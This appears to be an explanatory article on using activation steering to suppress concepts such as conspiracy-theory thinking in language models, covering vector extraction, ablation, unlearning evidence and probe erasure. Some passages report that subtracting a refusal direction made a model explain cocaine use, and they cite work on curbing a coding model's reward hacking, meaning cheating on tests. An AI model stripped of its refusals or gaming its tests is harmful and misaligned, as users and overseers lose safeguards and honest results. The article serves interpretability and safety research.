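# Using concept steering to suppress or remove unwanted concepts, such as conspiracy-theory thinking, from a language model

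## What a concept vector is, and three things "removing a concept" can mean

Concept steering changes how a large language model behaves by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. It doesn't require retraining the model or rewording the prompt. Researchers look for a direction in the activations that is associated with a concept, such as toxicity or refusal, and then push the activations along that direction or against it. In 2024, the AI company Anthropic amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet until the model said it was the bridge when asked about its physical form.

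That demonstration strengthened a concept, but a developer whose chatbot tells people that the moon landings were staged would want to weaken one. This looks possible. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* reports that a February 2026 paper in *Science* described a "conspiracy theorist" direction that researchers could strengthen or weaken. Whether weakening such a direction removes the concept from the model or only from its answers depends a good deal on what "the concept" and "removing" mean, and both are less obvious than they look.

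### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The easiest way to see how it processes them is probably to follow a single token through the network, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) do in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*.

First the model converts the token into a list of numbers, its embedding, which holds general information about the token regardless of the words around it. The model adds information about the token's position in the text, then passes the list through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in relevant information from other tokens, and a small network (a multi-layer perceptron), which processes the result. Each part takes the current list as input and adds its output to it. So the token "apple" has the same embedding everywhere, but after a few blocks its numbers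 can differ between a recipe and a story about phones. After the last block, the model turns the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token from among the likely ones. It then repeats the process to produce the following token.

An activation is the list of numbers that the model holds for one token at one layer. A list of, say, 4,000 numbers is also a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions in this space. A concept vector is a direction that researchers have found to track or influence one concept. To see how strongly an activation *h* involves the concept, they project it onto the vector *v*. If *v* has length one, the projection is the dot product *v·h*, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.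 We call this number the reading.

A higher reading may well mean more of a property that comes in degrees, such as loudness. Beckmann and Queloz argue that for other concepts, the reading is better understood as how salient the concept is for predicting the next token. A high reading on a conspiracy vector could therefore mean that a passage is strongly conspiratorial, or only that it is about conspiracies.

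*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same. Models seem to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, which is possible only if many concept vectors are not quite at right angles to each other. If two vectors of length one have a dot product of 0.2, pushing an activation five units against the first lowers its reading on the second by one unit. This is the simplest form of entanglement, where editing one concept changes another. The unwanted change is called an off-target effect.

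### Finding the direction

To find a concept vector, researchers usually start with two sets of text, one with the concept and one without. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for harmful requests. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and record the activation at a fixed layer for the last token of each prompt. They then estimate a direction that separates the two groups of activations.

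There are two standard estimates. The difference in means averages the activations in each group and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

Here μ₁ is the average activation with the concept, μ₀ is the average without it, and the division scales the vector to length one. The alternative is to train a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts from an activation whether the concept is present. Logistic regression fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that σ(*w·h* + *b*) is near one for activations with the concept and near zero for those without it, where σ maps any number to between zero and one. The weights, again scaled to length one, serve as the concept vector. The two methods can give quite different directions if each group of activations forms a long, thin cloud of points, because the first vector joins the centres of the clouds and the second is chosen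 to best separate them.

Neither method needs much data. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses 50 positive and 50 negative samples. MIT News reports that, for the concept "conspiracy theorist", the *Science* paper trained a different kind of pattern-finding algorithm on 100 prompts clearly related to conspiracies and 100 that were not.

A third method starts without labels: researchers train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits activations into a very large number of features, each active on few inputs. They then inspect the features to see which ones match concepts people recognise. Anthropic found its Golden Gate Bridge feature this way.

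The weakness of the two-set method is that the vector captures *every* systematic difference between the sets. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists common ones, including length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing. If the conspiracy prompts are angrier than the others and mention governments more often, the vector will also encode anger and governments. Karlekar and colleagues add a second problem, which cleaner data would not fix. A model may represent the same concept differently in different contexts, so that a direction learned from blunt harmful requests fits badly when the request is presented as role-play. By analogy, a vector built from posts about faked moon landings might miss polite insinuations about a vaccine trial. A vector should therefore be shown to work on text unlike its source text before anyone assumes that it represents the concept it is named after.

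### Pushing along it

The basic steering operation is addition. At a chosen layer, for each token, researchers replace the activation *h* with

h′ = h + αv

where α is a coefficient they choose. A positive α pushes towards the concept and a negative α pushes away from it. The later layers then carry on from the altered activation as if the model had produced it unaided.

If *v* has length one, adding α*v* to an activation *h* changes its reading from *v·h* to *v·h* + α. With α = −4, a token with a reading of 6 drops to 2, and a token with a reading of 0 drops to −4, even though it had no concept in it to remove. If the vector is a difference in means, steering against it moves activations in the direction from the first set's average towards the second's and, with a large enough coefficient, past it. Making a model "less conspiratorial" therefore means, in practice, making it more like whatever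 the researchers chose as the contrast. Two refinements are meant to avoid the overshoot. Ablation sets the reading to a fixed neutral value, and capping changes an activation only when its reading passes a limit.

None of these operations changes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so turning off the steering restores the original model.

### Suppression, erasure and deletion

Removing a concept from a model can mean three things, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

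Suppression means that the concept appears less in the model's answers, whether or not it remains inside the model. Asking the model a wide range of questions and reading its answers is a good way to test for suppression, but a poor way to test for any deeper change. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) illustrates this with a network that sorts inputs into classes. If the output unit for one class is deleted, the network can no longer name that class and so passes every test of its outputs, even though its hidden layers are unchanged.

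A subtler version of the same thing can happen in language models. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove that a direction in a model's activations can carry information yet have no effect on the model's output. If moving an activation along some direction adds the same amount to the score of every token in the vocabulary, that amount cancels when the scores become probabilities, and the answers stay the same. The theorem shows only that this is possible, but their experiments suggest that something like it does happen. In one test, they asked in what year, according to Elton John, Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for him and David Furnish. The right answer is 2005. A model that had gone through a standard "unlearning" procedure, meant to make it forget the source material, answered 2004, but a decoder trained to generate text from a slightly earlier layer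 of the same model produced 2005. One answer that is off by a year is weak evidence, but the researchers found the same gap between answers and hidden layers across three benchmarks, testing their decoders on questions held out from the decoders' training.

Erasure means that, after the activations are edited, a stated class of probes can no longer detect whether the concept is present. The claim covers only that class. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear probes trained on the usual convex losses do no better than a constant prediction exactly when the difference in means is zero, that is, when the average activation is the same with and without the concept.

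Activations with and without a concept can have equal averages and still be distinguishable. Suppose that, along some axis, half the activations with the concept sit at −1 and half at +1, while all those without it sit at 0. Both averages are 0, so a linear probe learns nothing, but a probe that first squares the value classifies every case correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that nonlinear probes may still recover a concept after linear erasure, and tests for this. A report of erasure is of little use if it omits which probes were tried and at which layers. The layers matter because an edit at layer 15 leaves layers 1 to 14 unchanged.

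Deletion, the strongest of the three, means changing the weights so that the model no longer contains the concept and cannot easily relearn it. Steering alone cannot do this because it doesn't change the weights. The natural check is a relearning test, which involves briefly training the edited model on related material and measuring how fast the concept returns. In experiments by Reisizadeh and colleagues, the same unlearning method cut a model's score for reproducing news articles word for word from 56.3 to 0.3. After further training on a small part of the removed material, the score rose back to 41.5.

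Any model can learn biology from biology textbooks, though, so relearning the subject is weak evidence that a model had kept the knowledge. Relearning it faster than a model that never had the knowledge is stronger evidence. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with a small model trained on English Wikipedia. After a common unlearning method, the model needed 13 million tokens of biology text to return to baseline performance on the subject. Models trained on data without biology needed 85 to 92 million, so the first model had evidently kept most of its biology knowledge. The paper also tested its own method, which confines biology to a reserved set of weights during training and then sets those weights to zero. A model treated this way needed 92 million tokens. Deletion therefore looks achievable, at least in a small model whose developers planned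 for it before training.

Removal has a worse record in models that are already trained. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main families of unlearning methods and finds none that produces "true forgetting", meaning a model equivalent to one retrained without the unwanted data. That standard is demanding even for a list of facts, and for a concept it is hard to say what it would require. To keep conspiracy thinking out of the training data, a developer would presumably have to exclude conspiracy forum posts, the articles debunking them, novels about conspiracies and a fair amount of political history.

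### Four things that "conspiracy-theory thinking" can mean

The most basic is knowledge, such as what flat-Earthers believe and which photographs they think are fake. A developer should want to keep this, because a model can't rebut a theory without knowing what it is. *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales, 2025) cites research in which conversations with language models reduced people's conspiracy beliefs.

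A model can also speak as a believer when asked, for example as a character in a novel or a simulated survey respondent. This ability is mostly worth keeping too, because a model that can't portray a believer convincingly is a worse writer. But it can also be used to produce propaganda in bulk, which is a reason to restrict some uses.

A model endorses a conspiracy theory when it tells the user in its ordinary voice, without being asked to play a role, that the moon landings were staged. This is the behavior a developer would most likely want to remove. Steering experiments make endorsement hard to distinguish from role-play. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* describes a steered model that claimed a satellite image of the Earth was part of a NASA plot to hide that the planet is flat. We can't tell from the text alone whether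 steering made the model play a character or changed what it will assert as itself.

Last, removing a concept can mean removing a general habit of inferring hidden plots. Psychologists treat this habit as a mindset, meaning background assumptions that make a person receptive to many particular theories. Corso and colleagues use psychologists' questionnaires to look for the same pattern in models. They found that models agreed more with broad statements that the truth is hidden from the public than with statements about UFOs. So a model can reject a specific theory and still lean towards the mindset behind it.

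A developer would want to reduce this habit but surely not eliminate it, because some conspiracies are real. Watergate was one, and companies do meet in secret to fix prices. A model that never inferred hidden coordination would be a poor assistant to a historian or a fraud investigator. The model should infer conspiracies only as strongly as the evidence supports, and it is far from clear that subtracting the same vector from every activation could achieve that.

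These distinctions affect how to build the vector and how to test the result. If one set of prompts is about conspiracies and the other is about unrelated things, the sets differ mainly in subject matter, so the resulting direction may track the topic as much as the belief. To isolate endorsement, both sets should discuss the same theories, with one asserting them and the other rebutting them. If the aim is to stop a model endorsing the chemtrail theory, a probe should still detect from the model's activations that a passage is about chemtrails, since the model needs that information to explain why the theory is wrong. If the aim were to delete the knowledge, the same probe result would count as a failure.

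## Conspiracy thinking in language models: questionnaires and steering demonstrations

Before trying to remove conspiracy thinking from a model, a developer needs to know roughly how much of it the model shows. Psychologists measure it in people by asking them how strongly they agree with statements about secrecy and hidden plots, usually on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Researchers have put the same statements to language models.

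### What the questionnaires found

In *Behind the Screen* (2024), Weber, Rutinowski and Pauly gave two conspiracy questionnaires to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a hundred times each. Neither model showed much conspiracy belief overall, but GPT-4 leaned strongly towards the view that the public is denied important information. Both models are now out of date, but Corso and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger study of newer ones.

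Four open-weight models with 24 to 32 billion parameters rated 126 statements, one at a time. The models were Gemma 3, a copy of Gemma 3 without its safeguards, Qwen3 and Mistral Small. The statements came from four questionnaires and were sorted into five groups after those that largely repeated each other were dropped. On average, the models agreed that the truth is hidden from the public (3.8) and, more weakly, that there are no coincidences (3.4). They were neutral or mildly opposed on secret groups holding power and on mistrust of science, and they rejected claims about UFOs (2.2). Qwen3 agreed least overall, and the Gemma without safeguards agreed most.

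A model can reject UFO cover-ups and still accept that nothing happens by accident. Corso and colleagues speculate that this is because developers train models against specific, well-known theories, while the general mindset is harder to target or gets less attention. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it, since they didn't compare a model before and after such training.

Another explanation for part of the pattern is that some of the broad statements are reasonable, so it would be odd to call agreement with them a defect in the models. One example is "politicians usually do not tell us the true motives for their decisions". People in an earlier survey averaged 4.05 on that statement, after conversion to the same scale, and the models averaged 3.9 on statements of this kind.

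The statements about coincidence are harder to defend. People averaged 2.9 on the claim that seemingly unconnected events often result from secret activities, while the models averaged 3.8, plus or minus half a point. The comparison is loose because the model figures appear to be averages over groups of statements, not answers to the exact question people saw. Still, this result is the best evidence that these models may have an unwanted habit of inferring hidden plots.

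The scores may not measure what the models endorse. Corso and colleagues describe their general approach as having a model predict how a person would respond. Even when no particular person is specified, a score of 3.9 may partly reflect how the model expects a typical person to respond, which would also explain why it is so close to the human average. A steering vector that stopped the model from asserting conspiracy theories in its own voice might therefore not change the score.

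What the study does establish is how easily a prompt can raise the scores. The researchers took statements from one of the five groups, listed them in the model's standing instructions as its beliefs, and tested it on the other groups, or on held-out statements from the same group. Average agreement rose above 4.5 on all five. Unrelated control questions hardly moved, apart from a slight rise in agreement with statements about being open-minded. (In people, conspiracy belief tends to go with *lower* scores on those statements, so the models' version of the mindset may not be quite the human one.)

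A model's answers without such a prompt are therefore a poor guide to what it can produce. Developers also can't assume that a neutral answer is safe. When Corso and colleagues gave the models demographic profiles to imitate, answers moved towards 3, the middle of the scale, which meant more agreement with theories the models had firmly rejected. A suppression method that only made a model noncommittal would appear to succeed on the "truth is hidden" statements and fail on the UFO ones.

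### Conspiratorial reasoning in other people's text

Questionnaires also don't show whether a model passes on a conspiracy theory's reasoning when a user asks for help with a text, which it may do without ever agreeing with the theory. *CONSPIRED* (Bates, Glockner and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for studying this.

The dataset labels ways of reasoning instead of topics, using traits from a handbook that cognitive scientists wrote for teachers and fact-checkers. There are six:

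- holding ideas that contradict each other
- overriding suspicion of official accounts
- assuming that the supposed conspirators have evil motives
- seeing oneself as a persecuted hero
- treating evidence against the theory as part of the plot
- reading random events as deliberate

The handbook lists a seventh trait, a default feeling that something must be wrong, but Bates and colleagues merged it with overriding suspicion because the two were hard to tell apart in writing.

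Two annotators spent 18 weeks marking these traits in excerpts from conspiracy articles. The training articles concern events before 2020, such as the death of Princess Diana, and the test articles concern later ones, such as COVID-19, so a classifier can't succeed just by learning which topics attract conspiracy theories. The annotators' agreement on which traits appeared and where was 0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is respectable for such a task, but it limits how precise any probe for these traits could be, because there is no single correct answer to recover if trained people often disagree about whether a paragraph shows overriding suspicion.

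Bates and colleagues then asked six models to make passages sound journalistic. Some passages came from the conspiracy articles and others from a collection of fact-checked false claims. The models reproduced the conspiratorial framing more readily than the fact-checked falsehoods. GPT-4o was more likely to push back when a passage assumed evil motives or explained away the evidence, and more likely to go along when it showed the other traits.

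Yet the models could also identify the traits of conspiratorial reasoning when asked, so they represented it and repeated it anyway. The dataset could supply the conspiratorial text for a concept vector, but every excerpt shows at least one trait, so someone would still have to write the contrasting text.

### The "conspiracy theorist" vector

The best-known attempt to steer conspiracy thinking is in a February 2026 *Science* paper by Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Enric Boix-Adserà and Mikhail Belkin. They looked for 512 concepts in five classes: fears, areas of expertise, moods, favourite places and personas.

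The training prompts determine what the vectors mean. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) reuse the same data and describe it in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. Each prompt asks for the model's thoughts on a general remark, such as "Life is what you make of it". Half the prompts begin with an extra instruction, for example to personify someone who is afraid of marriage, and the rest have no such instruction.

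MIT News describes the conspiracy prompts only as clearly related to conspiracies. If the prompts followed this recipe, only one of the two sets told the model to play a conspiracy theorist. The resulting vector would then represent role-play more than belief, and subtracting it would steer the model away from a role it doesn't play most of the time anyway.

The researchers used an algorithm called a Recursive Feature Machine to turn the two sets into a vector. It starts with the activations of all the prompts at one layer, labelled 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and learns which directions help tell them apart. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the work, describes two steps that the algorithm repeats.

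The first step fits a predictor based on similarity. The similarity between a training activation *x* and another activation *z* is

K(x, z) = exp(−(1/L) · √((x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)))

This similarity equals 1 when the two activations are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The number *L* controls how fast it falls, and the matrix *M* controls how much each direction contributes to the distance. At the start, *M* is the identity matrix, so every direction counts equally. The predictor *f(z)* is a weighted sum of the similarities between *z* and each training activation. The algorithm sets the weights so that *f* is near 1 for examples with the concept and near 0 for the rest.

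The second step finds the directions to which the predictor is sensitive. The gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction in which *f* rises fastest at *x*. The algorithm multiplies each gradient by its own transpose, which gives a matrix, and averages the matrices over the *n* training examples:

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

It then puts the new *M* into the similarity formula and refits the predictor. The distance then gives more weight to directions that affected the last prediction and less to the others. After several rounds, the concept vector is the top eigenvector of *M*, the direction along which the predictor varies most.

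For example, suppose each activation had only two numbers and the concept affected only the first. The gradients would all be close to (*g*, 0) for various values of *g*, so *M* would have the average of *g*² in its top-left corner and values near zero elsewhere. Its top eigenvector would be (1, 0), which is the concept's direction. But (−1, 0) would also be a top eigenvector, because multiplying a gradient by itself loses the sign. In the follow-up, Davarmanesh and colleagues choose the sign that makes readings increase with the labels.

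The researchers compute one vector per layer and steer at nearly all layers. According to UC San Diego, finding the patterns and steering with them took less than a minute on a single graphics processor and required fewer than 500 training samples.

The conspiracy results are striking but anecdotal. The researchers strengthened the conspiracy vector in a model that handles images and text, then asked it about the "Blue Marble", the photograph of the whole Earth taken from Apollo 17. The model answered in the tone of a conspiracy theorist. UC San Diego also reports that a steered model claimed the COVID vaccine was poisonous. ScienceBlog's *Peeking Inside the Secret Lives of AI Chatbots* adds that the image-and-text model had 90 billion parameters and that the vector also worked in Chinese, though it was learned only from English text.

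The transfer to Chinese is probably the most informative of these findings. A vector that captured only the English vocabulary of conspiracy forums shouldn't do much to a Chinese answer, so the direction seems to represent something more abstract than wording. But it looks at least as much like a character's voice as a set of beliefs, because the researchers also easily blended the conspiracy theorist with Shakespeare.

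### How many concepts can be steered?

ScienceBlog reports that steering worked on about 80% of the full set of 512 concepts in Llama 3.3 and about 63% in the older Llama 3.1, both with 70 billion parameters. UC San Diego quotes the *Science* paper as saying that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable".

The follow-up suggests that these figures may depend on the steering method as well as the models. The original method worked for 49.3% of concepts on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which made the model seem hard to steer. Davarmanesh and colleagues suspected that the method was learning the vector from the wrong token. It always used the activation of the same token, one of four formatting tokens that end every prompt. When they used a different one of the four, the success rate for steering towards fears rose from about 10% to about 75%.

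When a prompt begins with an instruction to act out a concept, later tokens attend to that instruction to varying degrees. At each layer, the new method picks whichever of the four tokens attends to the instruction most. Choosing tokens this way raised overall success to 78.2%.

The second change was to the labels. The original method gave every prompt with the instruction a label of 1, as though the instruction always had the same effect. But telling a model to act as someone afraid of snakes matters much more when the question is about its greatest fear than when it is about the colour of the sky. Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore replaced the 1 with a measure of the chosen token's attention to the instruction, so that prompts where the instruction mattered more got higher labels. The success rate rose to 94.8%.

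The choice of algorithm had a fairly small effect. With the better choice of tokens and the original labels, the Recursive Feature Machine steered 78.2% of concepts and a plain difference in means steered 74.4%.

These changes also affect which model scores higher. In the follow-up's tests with the original yes-or-no labels, the older 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 83.0% and the newer one 74.7%. With attention-based labels and the same amount of data, the older model scored 72.5% and the newer one 83.0%. These results are weak evidence about whether newer models are easier to steer.

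For anyone trying to remove a concept, the more important lesson is that failing to steer a model towards the concept doesn't show that it is gone. Llama 3.1 had the concepts it seemed to lack. If a developer had claimed to delete the model's representations of fears without editing the model at all, an auditor who tried to steer towards them with the original method would have found about nine in ten missing.

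The scoring method also makes the 94.8% figure generous. The researchers asked each steered model five questions per concept, tried several coefficients for each question, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer expressed the concept. A question counted as a success if *any* coefficient worked, so 94.8% is the success rate with the best coefficient for each question, whereas a deployed model would need a single setting for all of them. The attention-based labels were tested with ten coefficients and the original labels with six, but most of the improvement remained when both had the same range.

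### A conspiracy vector with scores

None of those percentages is specific to conspiracy thinking. The best source for that is *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which includes "Conspiracy" among nine steering targets on two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

They build the steering vector with a sparse autoencoder, taking a difference in means over its 16,384 features instead of over the raw activations. They discard features that are active too often to be specific and those that respond mainly to the start of a text, then keep the features with the largest positive and negative differences. Finally, they use a linear model of how adding a vector changes the features to find the vector that should produce the changes they want.

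To test the vector, they added it at layer 12 while the model completed the phrase "I think" a hundred times. GPT-4o mini graded the completions from 0 to 1 for how well they showed the target behaviour and, separately, for coherence. The final score is the product of the two grades.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| One autoencoder feature | 0.23 | 0.28 |
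| One feature, with side effects reduced | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Feature Guided Activation Additions | 0.37 | 0.41 |

A completion that earned 0.64 on both grades would score 0.41, so these are moderate successes at best. The new method scores highest on the smaller model and the simple difference in means scores highest on the larger one, both by narrow margins. The single feature scores lowest on both models. This fits the idea that conspiracy thinking is spread over many features. If so, switching off only the feature with the most promising label wouldn't remove it.

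Soo and colleagues also measured how much steering damaged Gemma-2-2B, using the vectors for conspiracy, anger and Christian evangelism. Scores on two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed close to normal at steering strengths below 50, fell sharply between 50 and 150, and ended up near zero. Grading coherence is sensible when strengthening a concept, and it would be even more important when suppressing one, because a model that produces gibberish would also pass a test that checked only for the absence of conspiracy content.

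### Turning up is not evidence of turning down

All the conspiracy results above come from strengthening the concept, not weakening it. MIT News says that the *Science* team could "enhance or minimize" its concepts, but the conspiracy answers that MIT News and UC San Diego describe all come from strengthening. Davarmanesh and colleagues list only positive coefficients for the 512-concept tests. Soo and colleagues test their conspiracy vector only by adding it.

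UC San Diego describes one concept, refusal, as turned down, and the resulting model explained how to use cocaine. MIT News describes the same kind of intervention as strengthening "anti-refusal". Both descriptions are fair because refusing a request has an obvious opposite, which is complying with it. The sentiment of a product review also has an opposite. Beaglehole and colleagues learned a vector from reviews with ratings of one to five, and by varying its coefficient they could move a model's own reviews smoothly from very negative to very positive. The opposite of a conspiracy vector is much less obvious. It could be careful reasoning about evidence, blanket trust in official accounts, or a change of subject.

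Even if the far end turned out to be harmless, successfully adding a vector shows only that the vector is enough to produce conspiratorial text. Suppression requires something closer to the converse, that conspiratorial text depends on the vector. Corso and colleagues raised agreement above 4.5 with a prompt alone. If that prompt works by increasing the model's activation along the same vector, subtracting the vector should weaken its effect. If it works partly through other directions, some of the effect will remain. Adding the vector can't distinguish these cases, because it produces conspiratorial answers in both.

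The follow-up's results across layers support the same conclusion. In a test on 25 concepts, steering about half the layers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 worked nearly as well as steering almost all of them. This helps with adding a concept, which takes only one set of layers that works, but removing a concept may mean dealing with every layer where it could reappear.

The direction that best separates two groups of activations isn't necessarily the one that moves one group onto the other. Beaglehole and colleagues therefore find it surprising, and unexplained, that vectors learned for detection steer so well. Since nobody knows why these vectors work for adding concepts, it isn't safe to assume that they work equally well for subtracting them.

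Suppression also has to meet a stricter standard than the test on the 512 concepts, which counted steering as successful if any one of several coefficients produced a good answer. A developer suppressing conspiracy thinking has to choose the coefficient in advance, and a single bad answer among many may count as a failure. A method could therefore steer 95% of concepts upwards and still be unreliable at suppressing any of them.

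Finally, the model may have little conspiracy thinking to subtract. An unsteered model asked about the Blue Marble photograph will normally answer that astronauts took it. If it gives the same answer after someone subtracts the conspiracy vector, the test doesn't show that the subtraction suppressed conspiracy thinking.

A fair test would begin with the cases where models do produce conspiratorial answers, which are statements about coincidence, prompts that supply conspiracy beliefs, and requests to rewrite conspiratorial articles. The researchers would subtract the vector at one fixed strength and grade every answer for coherence and content. Ideally, agreement that unconnected events are often the work of secret plotters would fall from 3.8 towards the human average of 2.9, while agreement that politicians hide their motives would stay roughly the same. The model would also still be able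 to point out conspiratorial reasoning in someone else's article.

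## The mathematics of turning a direction down, and what it guarantees

The simplest way to turn a concept down is to subtract its vector at one fixed strength. Other operations change fewer activations, or change each one by a different amount. Unlike subtraction, some of these are proven to stop a whole class of probes from detecting the concept.

We can compare them with a small example in which each activation has only two numbers. The concept vector is v = (0.8, 0.6), which has length one, and one token has the activation h = (3, 1). The token's reading is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.

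### Ways to lower a reading

Subtraction, which is steering with a negative coefficient, takes a chosen amount *a* off every reading:

h′ = h − a v

With a = 2, the activation (3, 1) becomes (1.4, −0.2), which has a reading of 1. A reading of 0.5 falls to −1.5.

Ablation subtracts exactly the reading that is there:

h′ = h − (v·h) v

Now (3, 1) becomes (0.6, −0.8), which has a reading of 0. Ablation sets every other activation's reading to 0 too, so it raises negative readings. If an article debunking the moon-landing hoax has a negative reading on a conspiracy vector, ablation moves its activation towards the concept.

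Researchers can also scale the term they subtract. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes doubling it to swap a concept for its absence. Doubling reverses the sign of the activation's reading along the direction, so 3 becomes −3. This seems a poor fit for conspiracy thinking, because the most conspiratorial passages would end up furthest on the negative side, where nobody knows what the vector represents.

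One-sided ablation removes only positive readings. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, use it to train vectors that can suppress a concept as well as add it:

h′ = h − max(0, v·h) v

The debunking article now keeps its negative reading. Capping is the same idea with an adjustable limit τ:

h′ = h − max(0, v·h − τ) v

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to discourage a coding model from cheating on tests. Capping at 1 moves (3, 1) to (1.4, −0.2), the same point as subtracting 2 did, but leaves the token with a reading of 0.5 unchanged.

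The table shows where three different starting readings end up.

| Operation | Reading of 3 | Reading of 0.5 | Reading of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 2 | 1 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reflection | −3 | −0.5 | 1 |
| One-sided ablation | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Cap at 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

Capping is most attractive when a concept appears in short bursts. Meek and colleagues noticed that readings on their cheating vector were especially volatile shortly before the model cheated, which suggested an edit that would limit the peaks without changing the rest of the model's reasoning.

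The limit is hard to choose. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which introduced the technique, set it from the distribution of readings over 912,000 responses. That paper uses a minimum reading, which Meek and colleagues call a floor, to keep a model in its usual assistant character. For conspiracy thinking, a sensible maximum might be the highest reading that commonly occurs in sober writing about conspiracies.

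All of these operations also shift the reading on any vector *w* that overlaps with *v*:

change in reading on w = (v·w) × change in reading on v

A second concept along *w* = (1, 0) has a reading of 3 on (3, 1) and an overlap of 0.8 with *v*. Ablation lowers the reading on *v* by 3, so the reading on *w* falls by 2.4, to 0.6. Capping at 1 lowers the reading on *v* by only 2, which leaves the reading on *w* at 1.4. An overlap of 0.8 is very large, and how much real concepts overlap has to be measured. But the side effect is proportional to the size of the edit, which is a good reason to prefer operations that leave most activations unchanged.

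### Why zero may not be neutral

Ablation treats a reading of 0 as the absence of the concept, but nothing in training makes that true. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that a model's typical level of most behaviours isn't "none", and that typical activations often lie far from the zero point. They correct for this by returning every reading to its average in text without the concept:

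h′ = h − (v·h) v + (v·μ₀) v

Here μ₀ is the average activation without the concept. The added constant makes the edit affine instead of linear. If text without the concept has an average reading of 1, the corrected ablation takes (3, 1) to (1.4, −0.2), while plain ablation lowers the reading to 0, one unit too far. The corrected version also raises a reading of 0.5 to 1, so it adds some of the concept to tokens whose reading was below the average.

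Marshall and colleagues can then add α(μ₁ − μ₀) to set the concept to any level. An α of 0 gives the average reading without the concept, and an α of 1 gives the average with it. Here α determines the final reading, whereas in ordinary steering it determines how far the activation moves.

In one recurrent language model, plain ablation produced nonsense, but the corrected version produced coherent text. However, the older *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that fixing parts of an image classifier at zero did much less damage than fixing them at their average over the training data. That average covered all the training images, so it isn't quite the same correction, but the result suggests that developers should find the neutral value by testing.

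The correction also depends on the text used to compute μ₀. If that text is recipes and small talk, μ₀ will probably have a lower value along a conspiracy vector than a careful history of Watergate does, and the correction will then reduce the history's value as if it were conspiratorial. Averaging over debunking articles and real investigations would give a more useful neutral point.

### Building the edit into the weights

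An ablation at one layer lasts only until a later layer writes along *v* again, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) ablates its vector at all 80 layers of a model. Ablating a random direction instead still changed the wording in 42 of 50 responses, although the behaviour under study survived. Any test of ablation therefore needs a random direction as a control.

Developers can get the same result by editing the weights once, so that no part of the network ever writes along *v* and the reading stays at 0 throughout. For every matrix *W* that writes to the activation, the edit is

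W′ = W − v vᵀ W

A matrix that would have added (3, 1) now adds (0.6, −0.8), the same result as ablating its output. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) lists the matrices that must be changed this way: the token and position embeddings, and the output matrices of the attention layers and the multi-layer perceptrons. Any constants that these parts add must be changed too.

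Capping and one-sided ablation can't be built into the weights this way, because they act only on activations with certain readings, and multiplying by a fixed matrix can't include that condition.

The edit is permanent and adds no computation when the model runs, but it doesn't delete the concept from the model. The edited model computes what the original would compute with ablation after every write, so any trace of the concept that remains after ablation also remains after the edit. If activations have 4,000 numbers, the edit removes one of those 4,000 dimensions, and the rest of what the model learned about conspiracies is still in its weights.

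### Hiding a concept from linear probes

Even when activations have no component along one vector, a probe can still find the concept along another. Researchers first dealt with this by repeating the ablation. In iterative nullspace projection, a method from 2020, they train a linear probe to detect the concept, ablate the probe's weight vector, and train a new probe on what remains, continuing until no probe does better than guessing.

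Every round destroys part of the activation. *LEACE*, a 2023 paper by Nora Belrose and colleagues, tested this method on BERT, a small, older language model, with parts of speech as the concept. After twenty rounds had removed 360 dimensions, a probe could still predict a word's part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. The paper's own method removed 17 dimensions.

That method follows from the paper's central result, that linear probes do no better than a constant prediction exactly when the average activations with and without the concept are equal. A linear probe's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average activation. With a convex loss, such as the one in logistic regression, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the average output. So if both groups have the same average activation, the probe does no better than if it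 gave that average output every time. If the averages differ, adding a small weight along the difference to the best constant probe lowers its cross-entropy loss, so some linear probe beats every constant.

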